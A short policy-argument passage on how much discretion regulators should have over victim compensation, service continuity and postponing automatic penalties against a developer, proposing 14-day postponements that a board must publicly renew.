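Officials need the most freedom over how to pay victims and keep services running, because delays could cause serious harm. They need much less freedom to protect a developer's owners, who can wait for a court to compensate them if the state was wrong. Officials should also be able to postpone an automatic penalty when enforcing it would be dangerous, but only for a short time. If each postponement ended after 14 days unless the board publicly renewed it, officials who wanted to spare a developer would have to keep defending that decision.
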